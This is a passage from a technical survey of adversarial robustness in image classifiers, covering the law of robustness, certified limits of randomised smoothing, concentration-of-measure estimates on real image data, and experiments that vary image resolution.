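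The number of extra examples that robustness requires depends on the kind of data as well as on n. In another of their tasks, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, and the number grows almost in proportion to n. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes every change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. This makes robustness on MNIST a poor guide to robustness on colour photographs, because most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed.

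### What extra data has recovered

Some of the extra examples don't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into ordinary error and a measure of whether the model's answer changes when the input changes slightly. A learner can check the second part without labels. They proved that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in the task of Schmidt and colleagues can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. A training method based on this idea also improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

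Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that additional training examples can widen the gap in test error between robust and ordinary models before narrowing it. Their proof covers normally distributed and binary data under ℓ∞ attacks.

Most of the additional data for CIFAR-10 has come from image generators. The original training set has 50,000 images. In 2018, the best published network had a robust accuracy of 47% at a budget of 8/255. By 2023, networks trained on as many as 50 million generated images had reached 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% with 500 million training samples. One of their models reached 71.7% after training only on generated images. Architectures and training methods also improved over these years, so the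 gain since 2018 isn't due to data alone.

The generators were trained on CIFAR-10, so they added no new photographs. They produced many plausible variations, which made it harder for a network to be robust only at the exact images it had seen. In experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, larger training sets helped less when the generated images were less realistic.

### Model size: the law of robustness

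A network with N adjustable parameters can generally fit N examples, but it may have to change its output sharply between them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a smooth fit takes about n times as many parameters. They measure smoothness by the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of distance, on a scale where the data have a typical length of about 1. If a network with M parameters fits N noisy examples, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

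√(N·n/M).

To keep this constant near 1, M has to be about N·n. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits the noise.

The proof starts with random labels, +1 or −1, and a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data is seen.

1. In a space that concentrates, a smooth function is close to its average almost everywhere. It can't equal +1 on one large set and −1 on another, so one of those two sets has a probability of at most about exp(−n/L²).
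2. Many of the N examples have the label that the function rarely produces. The probability that it fits them all is at most about exp(−N·n/L²).
3. A network with M parameters can represent about exp(M) distinguishable functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.
4. Some function in the class can therefore fit the data only if M is at least about N·n/L².

This proof uses the isoperimetric inequality, which earlier theorems used to prove that errors lie nearby, to limit how well a small network can memorise. The result is nearly the best possible, because placing a smooth bump of the right height at each of the N training points fits the data with N·(n + 1) parameters, n for each point's location and one for its label.

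For CIFAR-10, N·n is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10⁸. For the standard ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images at 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 1.9 × 10¹¹. The largest CIFAR-10 networks in the scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues had 316 million parameters, about twice N·n for CIFAR-10, but were still far from robust. This is consistent with the law, which gives a size that is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The networks were also trained on millions of generated images, and counting these would raise N·n well above the number of parameters.

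Photographs probably vary in far fewer than n independent directions, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing n with an effective dimension. The bump construction shows why this is reasonable, since each bump needs only k + 1 numbers if the data are spread over a sphere in a known k-dimensional subspace. Bubeck and Sellke also proved that the law holds for some curved surfaces with the intrinsic dimension in place of n.

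Choosing the effective dimension is much harder. One published estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension is about 40, which would reduce N·n to about 5 × 10⁷, nearly 4,000 times smaller than the figure for raw pixels. But a surface that is small compared with the scale of the data has a higher effective dimension. For a sphere of radius 0.1, it is 100 times the actual dimension. Bubeck and Sellke guess that ImageNet's effective dimension is about a hundredth of its pixel count. Using a larger count of 14 million images, they predict that good robust models need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, though they call the exercise highly speculative.

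The law only roughly matches the MNIST experiments they compare it with. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, it predicts 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from 10% to 90% at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at about 3 × 10⁶.

All of these predictions also set the unknown constants to 1. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to uneven mixtures and dependent sequences of data, and states the basic theorem with explicit constants. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant includes a factor of 1/512, as does the one in Bubeck and Sellke's formal theorem. Under idealised conditions, even if CIFAR-10's labels were pure noise, the proven bound would require a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters. The theorem establishes how the required size grows with N and n,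 but the figures of 10⁸ and 10¹¹ are extrapolations.

The law also applies only to networks whose training error is below the level of the label noise. A small smooth classifier may fit noiseless labels perfectly, and if the labels are noisy, one can stop training before the network starts to memorise them. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption that the data concentrate, but still considers networks that fit noisy data. Compressing a large trained network into a small one doesn't help, because the bound applies to the small network too.

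### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Measuring robust accuracy with attacks gives only an upper bound. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated distance can alter its answer. Randomised smoothing builds such a defence from any classifier. It adds independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

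If that label has a probability p above one half among the noisy copies, no change with an ℓ2 size below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can give another label the majority. This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used to predict the distance to the nearest error of an ordinary classifier with a flat boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case for the vote, so for the smoothed classifier the formula is a guarantee. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58, and n doesn't appear in the calculation.

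For a fixed ℓ2 radius, the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks as the input dimension n grows. Changing every coordinate by ε gives a change of ℓ2 size ε√n, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √n. An ℓ2 radius of 0.58 covers changes of 2.7 brightness levels per value in a 32-by-32 colour image, but only 0.4 levels in a 224-by-224 one. If p stays at 0.99, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for the smaller image requires noise with a σ of 0.75. Certifying 4/255 for the larger image requires a σ of 2.6, which is 2.6 times the range from black to white.

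Other kinds of noise don't solve this problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a large class of noise with independent coordinates, the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Gaussian noise achieves that rate, while uniform noise over a small cube does worse. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proved a similar limit for every smoothing method whose certificate uses only the probability of the correct label. A certificate that uses more information about the classifier might do better, but one such method is about 100 times slower.

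The ℓ2 radius has no such general decline. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the radius shrinks as n grows, because an upper bound on it contains a factor of 5/√n. But the bound multiplies this factor by the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√n for normal noise. The factors of √n cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ whatever the dimension.

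A classifier can also tolerate more noise when the extra pixels are redundant. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts an early argument that this lets smoothing scale to large images. Enlarging a 32-by-32 image to 224 by 224 can be done by replacing each pixel with 49 copies. Averaging the copies reduces the noise by a factor of 7, so σ can be 7 times as large for the same accuracy. The ℓ2 radius then grows by the same factor as √n, and the ℓ∞ radius doesn't shrink. Real high-resolution photographs contain some new detail, so they fall between this case and the case of constant σ.

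These limits apply to the robustness that can be proved with smoothing. A smoothed classifier may withstand larger changes than its certificate covers, and other defences may be robust without any certificate.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table lists the most robust model in each category and the most accurate ordinary model for the same images.

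| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so progress on this test has been slow. ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in its perturbation budget, number of classes and photographs, so the lower score on ImageNet isn't evidence about input dimension.

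Ordinary accuracy is lower in every category, partly because the most accurate ordinary models use better architectures. When Bunzel compared only models with identical architectures, the mean loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

These losses don't settle the dispute between Tsipras and Yang. A network would lose accuracy if it gave up useful but non-robust features, or if it had too few examples to learn robustness properly. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so its larger loss fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

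Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much larger networks and more data could improve robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted a formula in which the loss under attack is the sum of a term that shrinks as the network grows, a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows, and a constant. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude.

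The ceiling may come from the test rather than the networks. AutoAttack fooled the researchers' best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three of the researchers tried to label the altered versions. If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now clearly showed something else. Under the error-region definition, a model makes no mistake when it changes its label to match what the picture now shows.

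Without the invalid images, the best model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The human figures come from a small sample of three people. The attack also targeted the network, so these figures don't show how people would do against changes designed to fool them. But if the estimates are roughly right, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some 32-by-32 pictures show, and no classifier could reach 100% on this test without mislabeling some pictures.

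## Measurements of real data against the theorems' assumptions

The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial examples for all but a share of about U·exp(−πn·MSE) of a class. If the density bound U grows as exp(λn) for some rate λ, that share becomes exp((λ − π·MSE)·n), and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the MSE exceeds λ/π. Whether the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends on how quickly the volume of an image class shrinks as the number of pixels n grows.

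### What a robust classifier requires

Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that this shrinking is necessary for robustness. A class is localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−an), for some a > 0. (The paper's term is "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.) If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localised, and if the classes are equally common, all of them must be.

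The proof compares volumes. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier withstands every change of ℓ2 size ε on nearly all of the data.

1. For at least one class, say "cat", the classifier is robust on nearly all members.
2. Those cats lie in the core of the cat region, which consists of the points whose neighbours within ε all have the label "cat".
3. Expanding the core by ε gives a set that still fits inside the cat region. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the nth root of the expanded set's volume is at least the nth root of the core's volume plus the nth root of the volume of a ball of radius ε.
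4. The cat region fits inside the unit ball, so the small ball's nth root is at least ε times that of the cat region. The core therefore has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the cat region's volume, which is less than exp(−εn).

As the dimension grows, more of a ball's volume lies near its surface. An outer layer 1% of the radius thick holds 3% of the volume in three dimensions, 63% in 100 dimensions, and all but about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ in 3,072 dimensions.

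Pal and colleagues assume that the data stay at least ε from the edge of the unit ball. This assumption alone confines the data to (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball's volume, so their theorem adds little in that setting. The proof of the cube theorem gives a more useful version for images. If a label covers at most half of the cube, its safe points fill at most exp(−πn·MSE) of the cube. A classifier can therefore protect most of such a class only if the class is localised at a rate of at least π·MSE. For an MSE of 10⁻⁴, or about 2.5 brightness levels per value, that rate is only 0.0003.

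Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because all the classes could share the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must have a set that holds nearly all of its probability, and almost none of the class's probability can lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier is then robust if it gives a class's label to every point within ε of that class's set and no other. The construction works for sets of any volume, but sets that fill too much of the space can't be that far apart.

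One of their examples shows how a class can fall outside the sphere theorem's guarantee. The first class lies within 0.1 of a point P on the sphere, with every distance in that range equally likely. This concentrates so much probability near P that U is infinite. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut between the two classifies every point correctly. A change of 0.01 can fool it on only a tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, on almost none of the second. The sphere theorem guarantees nothing for the first class because its U is infinite, and nothing for the second because its label covers more than half of the sphere.

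### How little of the cube images fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated λ for three image collections: VegSeed (photographs of vegetable seeds), Food-30 (photographs of food) and ResynthDB (AI-generated pictures, classified by which generator made them). For each class, they computed the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then found the smallest box aligned with those directions that contained every image in the class, and set λ to minus the logarithm of its volume, divided by n.

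Such a box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a 96-by-96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so the researchers flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed the originals until each class had at least 30,000.

| Images | Average class, 32 × 32 | Average class, 96 × 96 | Whole collection, 32 × 32 | Whole collection, 96 × 96 |
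|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

A box with a λ of 0.80 has the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.45, and a box with a λ of 2.91 has the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.054. In 27,648 dimensions, a λ of 2.91 makes U at least 10³⁴⁹⁰⁰.

For VegSeed, the cube theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless the MSE exceeds about 0.25 (0.80/π) at the lower resolution and 0.93 at the higher one. An MSE of 0.25 is enough to turn any image a uniform mid-grey, and an MSE of 1 is enough to turn black into white. Real attacks in the same study typically needed an MSE between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, at least 2,500 times smaller than the lower threshold.

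The values of λ are rough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the altered copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. The box also comes out too thin in the directions of least variation when there are barely more images than dimensions. For independent, normally distributed data, this error would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 by 96 pixels but only 0.03 at 32 by 32, so it could explain part of the increase in λ with resolution. The error could be larger here because the hundred copies of each photograph are far from independent.

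The shape of the box causes an error in the other direction, because a tilted box can extend outside the cube. For 30,000 images of random noise at 32 by 32 pixels, which fill the cube evenly, the method would give a λ of about −0.8 instead of zero.

None of these errors is likely to be large enough for the theorem to give a guarantee at an MSE of 10⁻⁴, which would require λ to be below 0.0003. Lossless compression gives a separate lower bound on λ. Suppose a file format saves a share s of the usual 8 bits per value on most images of a class. Those images are then among at most 2^(8(1−s)n) of the 2^(8n) possible images, so λ is at least 8s·ln 2, or about 5.5s. A saving of just 1% makes λ at least 0.055, and formats such as PNG usually save far more than that on photographs.

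Image classes are localised enough that a robust classifier could exist, but this doesn't show that one does. The whole ResynthDB collection is almost as localised as a single class, so its classes may lie in much the same small region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues didn't measure the separation between classes, and they consider Pal and colleagues' full condition generally intractable to check for real images.

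### Thickening the data with noise

Shafahi and colleagues suggested adding uniform noise to images that lie on a thin surface, where U is infinite, but they didn't calculate how large U is once the noise is added.

If the noise changes each value by up to a in either direction, the density can't exceed (1/(2a))ⁿ, so λ is at most ln(1/(2a)). For a class on a surface with k dimensions, the noise has to fill only the other n − k directions, and λ is about

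(1 − k/n) · ln(1/(2a)).

With a = 8/255 and k much smaller than n, this is 2.8, and the theorem requires an MSE of at least 0.88. To get a guarantee at an MSE of 10⁻⁴ for such a class, either the noise would have to span 99.97% of the range from black to white or, with a still at 8/255, the surface would have to have all but about 17 of the 150,528 dimensions of a 224-by-224 colour image. Noise that leaves a picture recognisable therefore makes U finite, but the resulting guarantee is still vacuous.

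### How fast a set of errors expands

The theorems of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody and of Dohmatob don't depend on volume, so they can still apply when λ is large. They assume a classifier that errs on a few per cent of inputs, and they imply small adversarial changes only if every set containing that share of the data expands quickly to cover nearly all of it. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested this on image collections by looking for sets that expand slowly. If a classifier made all of its errors in such a set, few other images would be within ε of an error.

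Nobody can search every possible set, so the researchers used sets built from simple shapes. For ℓ∞ changes, they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. For ℓ2 changes, they built the error set from balls. They proved that the result for the best set of each kind converges to the true answer as the number of shapes and the number of images grow together, but their search for the best set was only approximate.

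An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2018 misclassified 12.7% of ordinary test images and 53.0% under attacks with a budget of 8/255. By comparison, the set found by the search held 14.2% of the images before expansion and 29.2% after it. The gap between the estimated limit and the measured error rate under attack was much smaller on MNIST, where the two were 8.3% and 10.7%.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces, such as the set of all images whose average brightness exceeds some threshold. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can raise the average by at most 0.031, so the expansion adds only images whose average was already within 0.031 of the threshold. They used principal components to choose candidate directions for the half-space and an exact formula to calculate each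 image's distance from it.

The method was checked on 30,000 normally distributed points with 784 coordinates, for which the right answer is known. For a set holding half of the distribution and an ε of 1, the method estimated that the expanded set holds 84.18% of the distribution, and the exact value is 84.13%. A search using boxes found only sets whose expansion covered every point.

The table gives the share of test images in the error set before and after expansion.

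| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

An expanded set can't be smaller than the original set, so at an error rate of 5%, the true minimum size of the expanded set for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is between 5% and about 6.3%. The researchers measured the expansion on images kept out of the search, so overfitting can't explain the result. Concentration therefore forces a classifier with 5% error to lose at most about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy under attack, while the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the 2026 leaderboard loses 18 points.

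The ℓ2 measurements also limit what the theorem about smooth image generators can guarantee. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues report a set with a flat boundary that held 5.27% of test images, and 6.47% after an expansion of 0.98. If the images came from a generator with normal latent vectors and Lipschitz constant L, the expanded set would have to hold at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.0527) + 0.98/L)

of them, so L must be at least about 9. For ten equally common classes, the theorem limits the mean distance to another label to 0.47L. That limit is at least 4, while the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

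### Errors that a real classifier would make

A classifier could in principle be wrong about all the brightest images and right about everything else, but no training method would produce it. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal classifier may not be learnable. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) objected to the earlier estimates, including their own, on these grounds. They proved that for two normally distributed classes, the slowest-expanding set lies at the end of one class farthest from the other, where points are easiest to classify. Real classifiers err mostly near the boundary between the classes.

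To get a more realistic limit, they required the error set to contain ambiguous images, and they measured ambiguity using human judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. To calculate an image's label uncertainty, they started with 1, subtracted the share of people who chose its official label, and added the share who chose the most popular other label. The result ranges from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, but about 400 scored above 1.2 and appear to be mislabelled. The images that leading robust networks got wrong had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23.

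Zhang and Evans then searched for slowly expanding sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an ordinary error rate of at least 8%, they estimated a maximum robust accuracy of about 82% at 8/255, compared with 90% when they ignored the labels. The best network in 2021 reached 66%, and more than half of the gap to the estimated 82% has since closed.

A better search could find a set that expands more slowly, so the 82% isn't a proven ceiling. Zhang and Evans built their sets from cubes, and the earlier search, which used boxes and no labels, also stopped near 82%. Some of the drop from 90% may come from the choice of shapes, although the search with cubes gave higher limits when they removed the uncertainty condition. The estimate also doesn't apply to a classifier whose errors are less ambiguous than those of the networks they studied.

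### Images that two classes can share

All of these estimates assume that the classifier already makes errors. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found a limit that also applies to classifiers with no ordinary errors. If images of a cat and a horse are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can change both into the image halfway between them, and any classifier must then get at least one wrong.

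Two images from different classes can be paired if they are within 2ε of each other, where ε is the largest change the attacker can make. If each class has N images and at most M pairs can be formed without reusing an image, every classifier has an error rate of at least M/(2N) under attack, and some classifier achieves exactly that rate on those images. For whole distributions, the pairing becomes a transport problem, which is to find the smallest amount of probability that must move farther than 2ε to turn one class's distribution into the other's. The lowest possible error rate is half of 1 minus that amount.

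Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ changes, the classes were so far apart that the limit was uninformative. For ℓ2 changes, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the limit requires. This gap grew with the budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training stopped converging at a budget of 1.5. The budget needed to reduce every classifier to guessing was much larger for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets, so by this measure its classes are the best separated.

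This measure has the same weakness as the nearest-image distances of Yang and colleagues, because a finite sample can make classes look more separate than they are. Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the problem exactly for two normal distributions with opposite means. An ℓ∞ attacker can move each coordinate's mean towards zero by up to ε, which makes the class means equal in every coordinate where they are within ε of zero. The weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with means of 0.054 and −0.054, therefore become identical in both classes at an ε of 0.054, and a classifier that uses only those features can only guess. Sampled points from the two classes would still be much more than 2ε apart, so the pairing method would find no pairs and give a minimum error rate of zero, when the true minimum is 50%.

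If a sample contains close pairs of examples from different classes, that is evidence of a real limit on robustness, but the absence of such pairs is weak evidence that the classes are separate. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives limits from the geometry of the full class distributions, and nobody knows those distributions for photographs.

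## Experiments that change image resolution

Researchers can also test the role of dimension directly by changing the resolution of a set of images, keeping the pictures and labels the same, and attacking networks trained at each resolution. These experiments are more informative than comparisons between existing image collections. Networks for ImageNet are easier to fool than networks for MNIST, and a standard ImageNet input has 192 times as many dimensions. But ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of 10, and it shows animals and objects in varied scenes instead of single digits on a plain background. Any of these differences could explain why its networks are easier to fool.

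### Enlarging digits by copying pixels

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels, n, by b² but adds no information. They proved that this increases the ℓ2 robustness of the best possible classifier by exactly a factor of b. Every classifier for the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for at least a share p of the images if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share.

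The proof converts a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other.

1. Take any classifier for large images and put a copying step in front of it. The combination classifies small images, so by assumption a change of at most ε fools it on a share p of them. Copying repeats each altered value b² times, which multiplies the ℓ2 size of the change by b. A change of at most bε therefore fools the large classifier.
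2. For the converse, take any classifier for small images and put a step in front of it that averages each block. By assumption, a change of at most bε fools this combination on a share p of the large images. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so averaging divides the ℓ2 size of the change by at least b. A change of at most ε therefore fools the small classifier.

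Since ε² and n both grow by a factor of b², the MSE needed to fool the best classifier is the same at every size, so copying pixels does not in principle make defense harder.

Ordinary training didn't achieve this. The networks became much easier to fool as the digits grew, even when Shafahi and colleagues measured the attack by its total ℓ2 size, so the MSE needed to fool them must have fallen faster than 1/n. This may be partly because only the fully connected layer changed with the image size, so each convolutional filter covered a smaller part of a larger digit.

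In adversarially trained networks, doubling the width of the digit images from 28 to 56 pixels doubled the size of the ℓ2 perturbations they withstood, and going to 112 pixels doubled it again, consistent with the theorem. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the best possible robustness. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because networks that reached only half of the best possible distance at every image size would show the same doubling.

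Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56 MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 images. Both tasks have ten classes, and their dimensions are almost the same (3,136 and 3,072), but the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension. However, the enlarged digits contain only 784 independent values, so the comparison is less even than it looks. They also suggest that CIFAR-10 has a worse fundamental limit on robustness because its classes are more spread out. But Bhagoji and colleagues measured larger ℓ2 distances between the CIFAR-10 classes they tested than between the MNIST ones, which is evidence for the opposite. Poor training could therefore explain much of the difference in vulnerability.

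### Enlarging photographs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took more care to keep their networks comparable when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels wide by copying pixels. They gave every network the same number of parameters and spread out the points that each filter reads, so that it always covered about the same part of the picture. The vulnerability of ordinary networks still grew with √n, which rises eightfold over this range. Strong adversarial training removed this dependence, as if the networks first averaged each block of copied pixels. The test used very small changes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of one brightness level.

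Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no detail, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested real photographs. They grouped about 80,000 ImageNet pictures into 12 classes, at 256 by 256 pixels, and made smaller versions. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way as it had with the enlarged images. But adversarial training gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size pictures than on the smaller versions. Shrinking a photograph leaves an attacker fewer pixels to change, but it also discards detail that a robust network can use.

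The measured vulnerability also depends on when training stops. On the largest CIFAR-10 images, training past the point of lowest test loss slightly improved accuracy but made the networks considerably more vulnerable.

### Changing only the attacker's pixels

Training a new network for each image size changes both the network and the attacker's options. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) kept the network fixed, using a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with inputs of 384 by 384 pixels. Fort enlarged small CIFAR images to this size and used the network to detect images from outside the collection it had learned. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random outside image as more likely to be from outside than a random image from the collection, so guessing scores 50%.

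Without an attack, the detector scored 97.98%. An ℓ∞ change of 1/255 to the original 32-by-32 pixels lowered the score to 93.11%, while a change of the same size to the enlarged pixels lowered it to 41.33%. The enlarged image gave the attacker 144 times as many values to control. With another measure of how foreign an image is, the score fell from 97.11% to 90.13% when the attacker changed the original pixels and to 71.84% when the attacker changed the enlarged ones. An ideal attacker can't do worse with the enlarged pixels, because enlarging a change to the original pixels doesn't increase its ℓ∞ size. The experiment measured how large the advantage can be, but on small samples of 32 to 128 attacked images.

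Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, also kept each network fixed but let the attacker change only m randomly chosen coordinates or directions out of n. They tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ℓ2 changes with budget ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε·√(m/n), which agrees with the earlier finding by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard. For ℓ∞ changes, it depended on ε·m/n. To match the success rate of an attacker who controls every pixel value, one who controls 10% of them therefore needs an ℓ2 budget 3.2 times as large or an ℓ∞ budget ten times as large.

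A linear classifier follows the same rule for ℓ∞ changes, because a random 10% of its weights contributes about 10% of the sum of all the weights' absolute values.

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that an attacker limited to m dimensions is effectively in the same position as one facing m-dimensional data. That doesn't hold for networks trained separately at each input size, because standard initialisation gives networks with fewer inputs larger weights. This is why vulnerability to ℓ∞ changes grew in proportion to m in Godfrey and colleagues' experiments, but only in proportion to the square root of the input dimension in those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

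### Photographs at four resolutions

The largest study is by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who shrank high-resolution images instead of enlarging small ones. They used the three collections whose λ they had estimated: VegSeed (4,500 images in 15 classes), Food-30 (15,000 in 30) and ResynthDB (17,411 in 10). They used each collection at widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, so n ranged from 12,288 to 480,000.

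The experiments used four architectures: MobileNet, ResNet-50, EfficientNet, and a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. Each had four versions: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, one that compressed its inputs as JPEG files, and one that used another network to remove noise from its inputs. Training every version on three image datasets at four resolutions produced 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

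The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed. For each network, the researchers recorded the MSE at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network originally classified correctly. The table shows this MSE, in millionths, for the most robust network at each resolution.

| Images | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
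| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23-fold |

On Food-30 and ResynthDB, all 32 combinations of architecture and defence, not just the best networks, were easier to fool at 400 pixels than at 64. The MSE needed to fool them fell by a factor of 5 to 28 on Food-30 and 6 to 342 on ResynthDB.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest on ResynthDB because its classes depend on weaker cues. The classes are the AI generators that made the pictures, and their pictures may differ mainly in fine traces that shrinking removes. If so, the networks had to rely on different evidence at different resolutions, even though the pictures showed the same things.

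The choice of network affected robustness more than the resolution did. Among the 16 Food-30 networks at 400 pixels, fooling the most robust took 140 times the MSE that fooling the least robust did. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 400 pixels was also harder to fool than any undefended network at 64 pixels. Accuracy on unaltered images was typically better at higher resolution, so a high-resolution network could still classify more images correctly under very weak attacks.

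### Total change and change per pixel

These results are in MSE. The total ℓ2 size of the changes is √(MSE × n), and n rises 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels. For the most robust Food-30 networks, the ℓ2 size needed for 90% success is √(0.000316 × 12,288), or about 2.0, at the lowest resolution, and √(0.0000568 × 480,000), or about 5.2, at the highest. The high-resolution network is therefore 2.6 times as robust in ℓ2, although it is less robust in MSE. For ResynthDB, the ℓ2 size rises only from 0.93 to 1.22.

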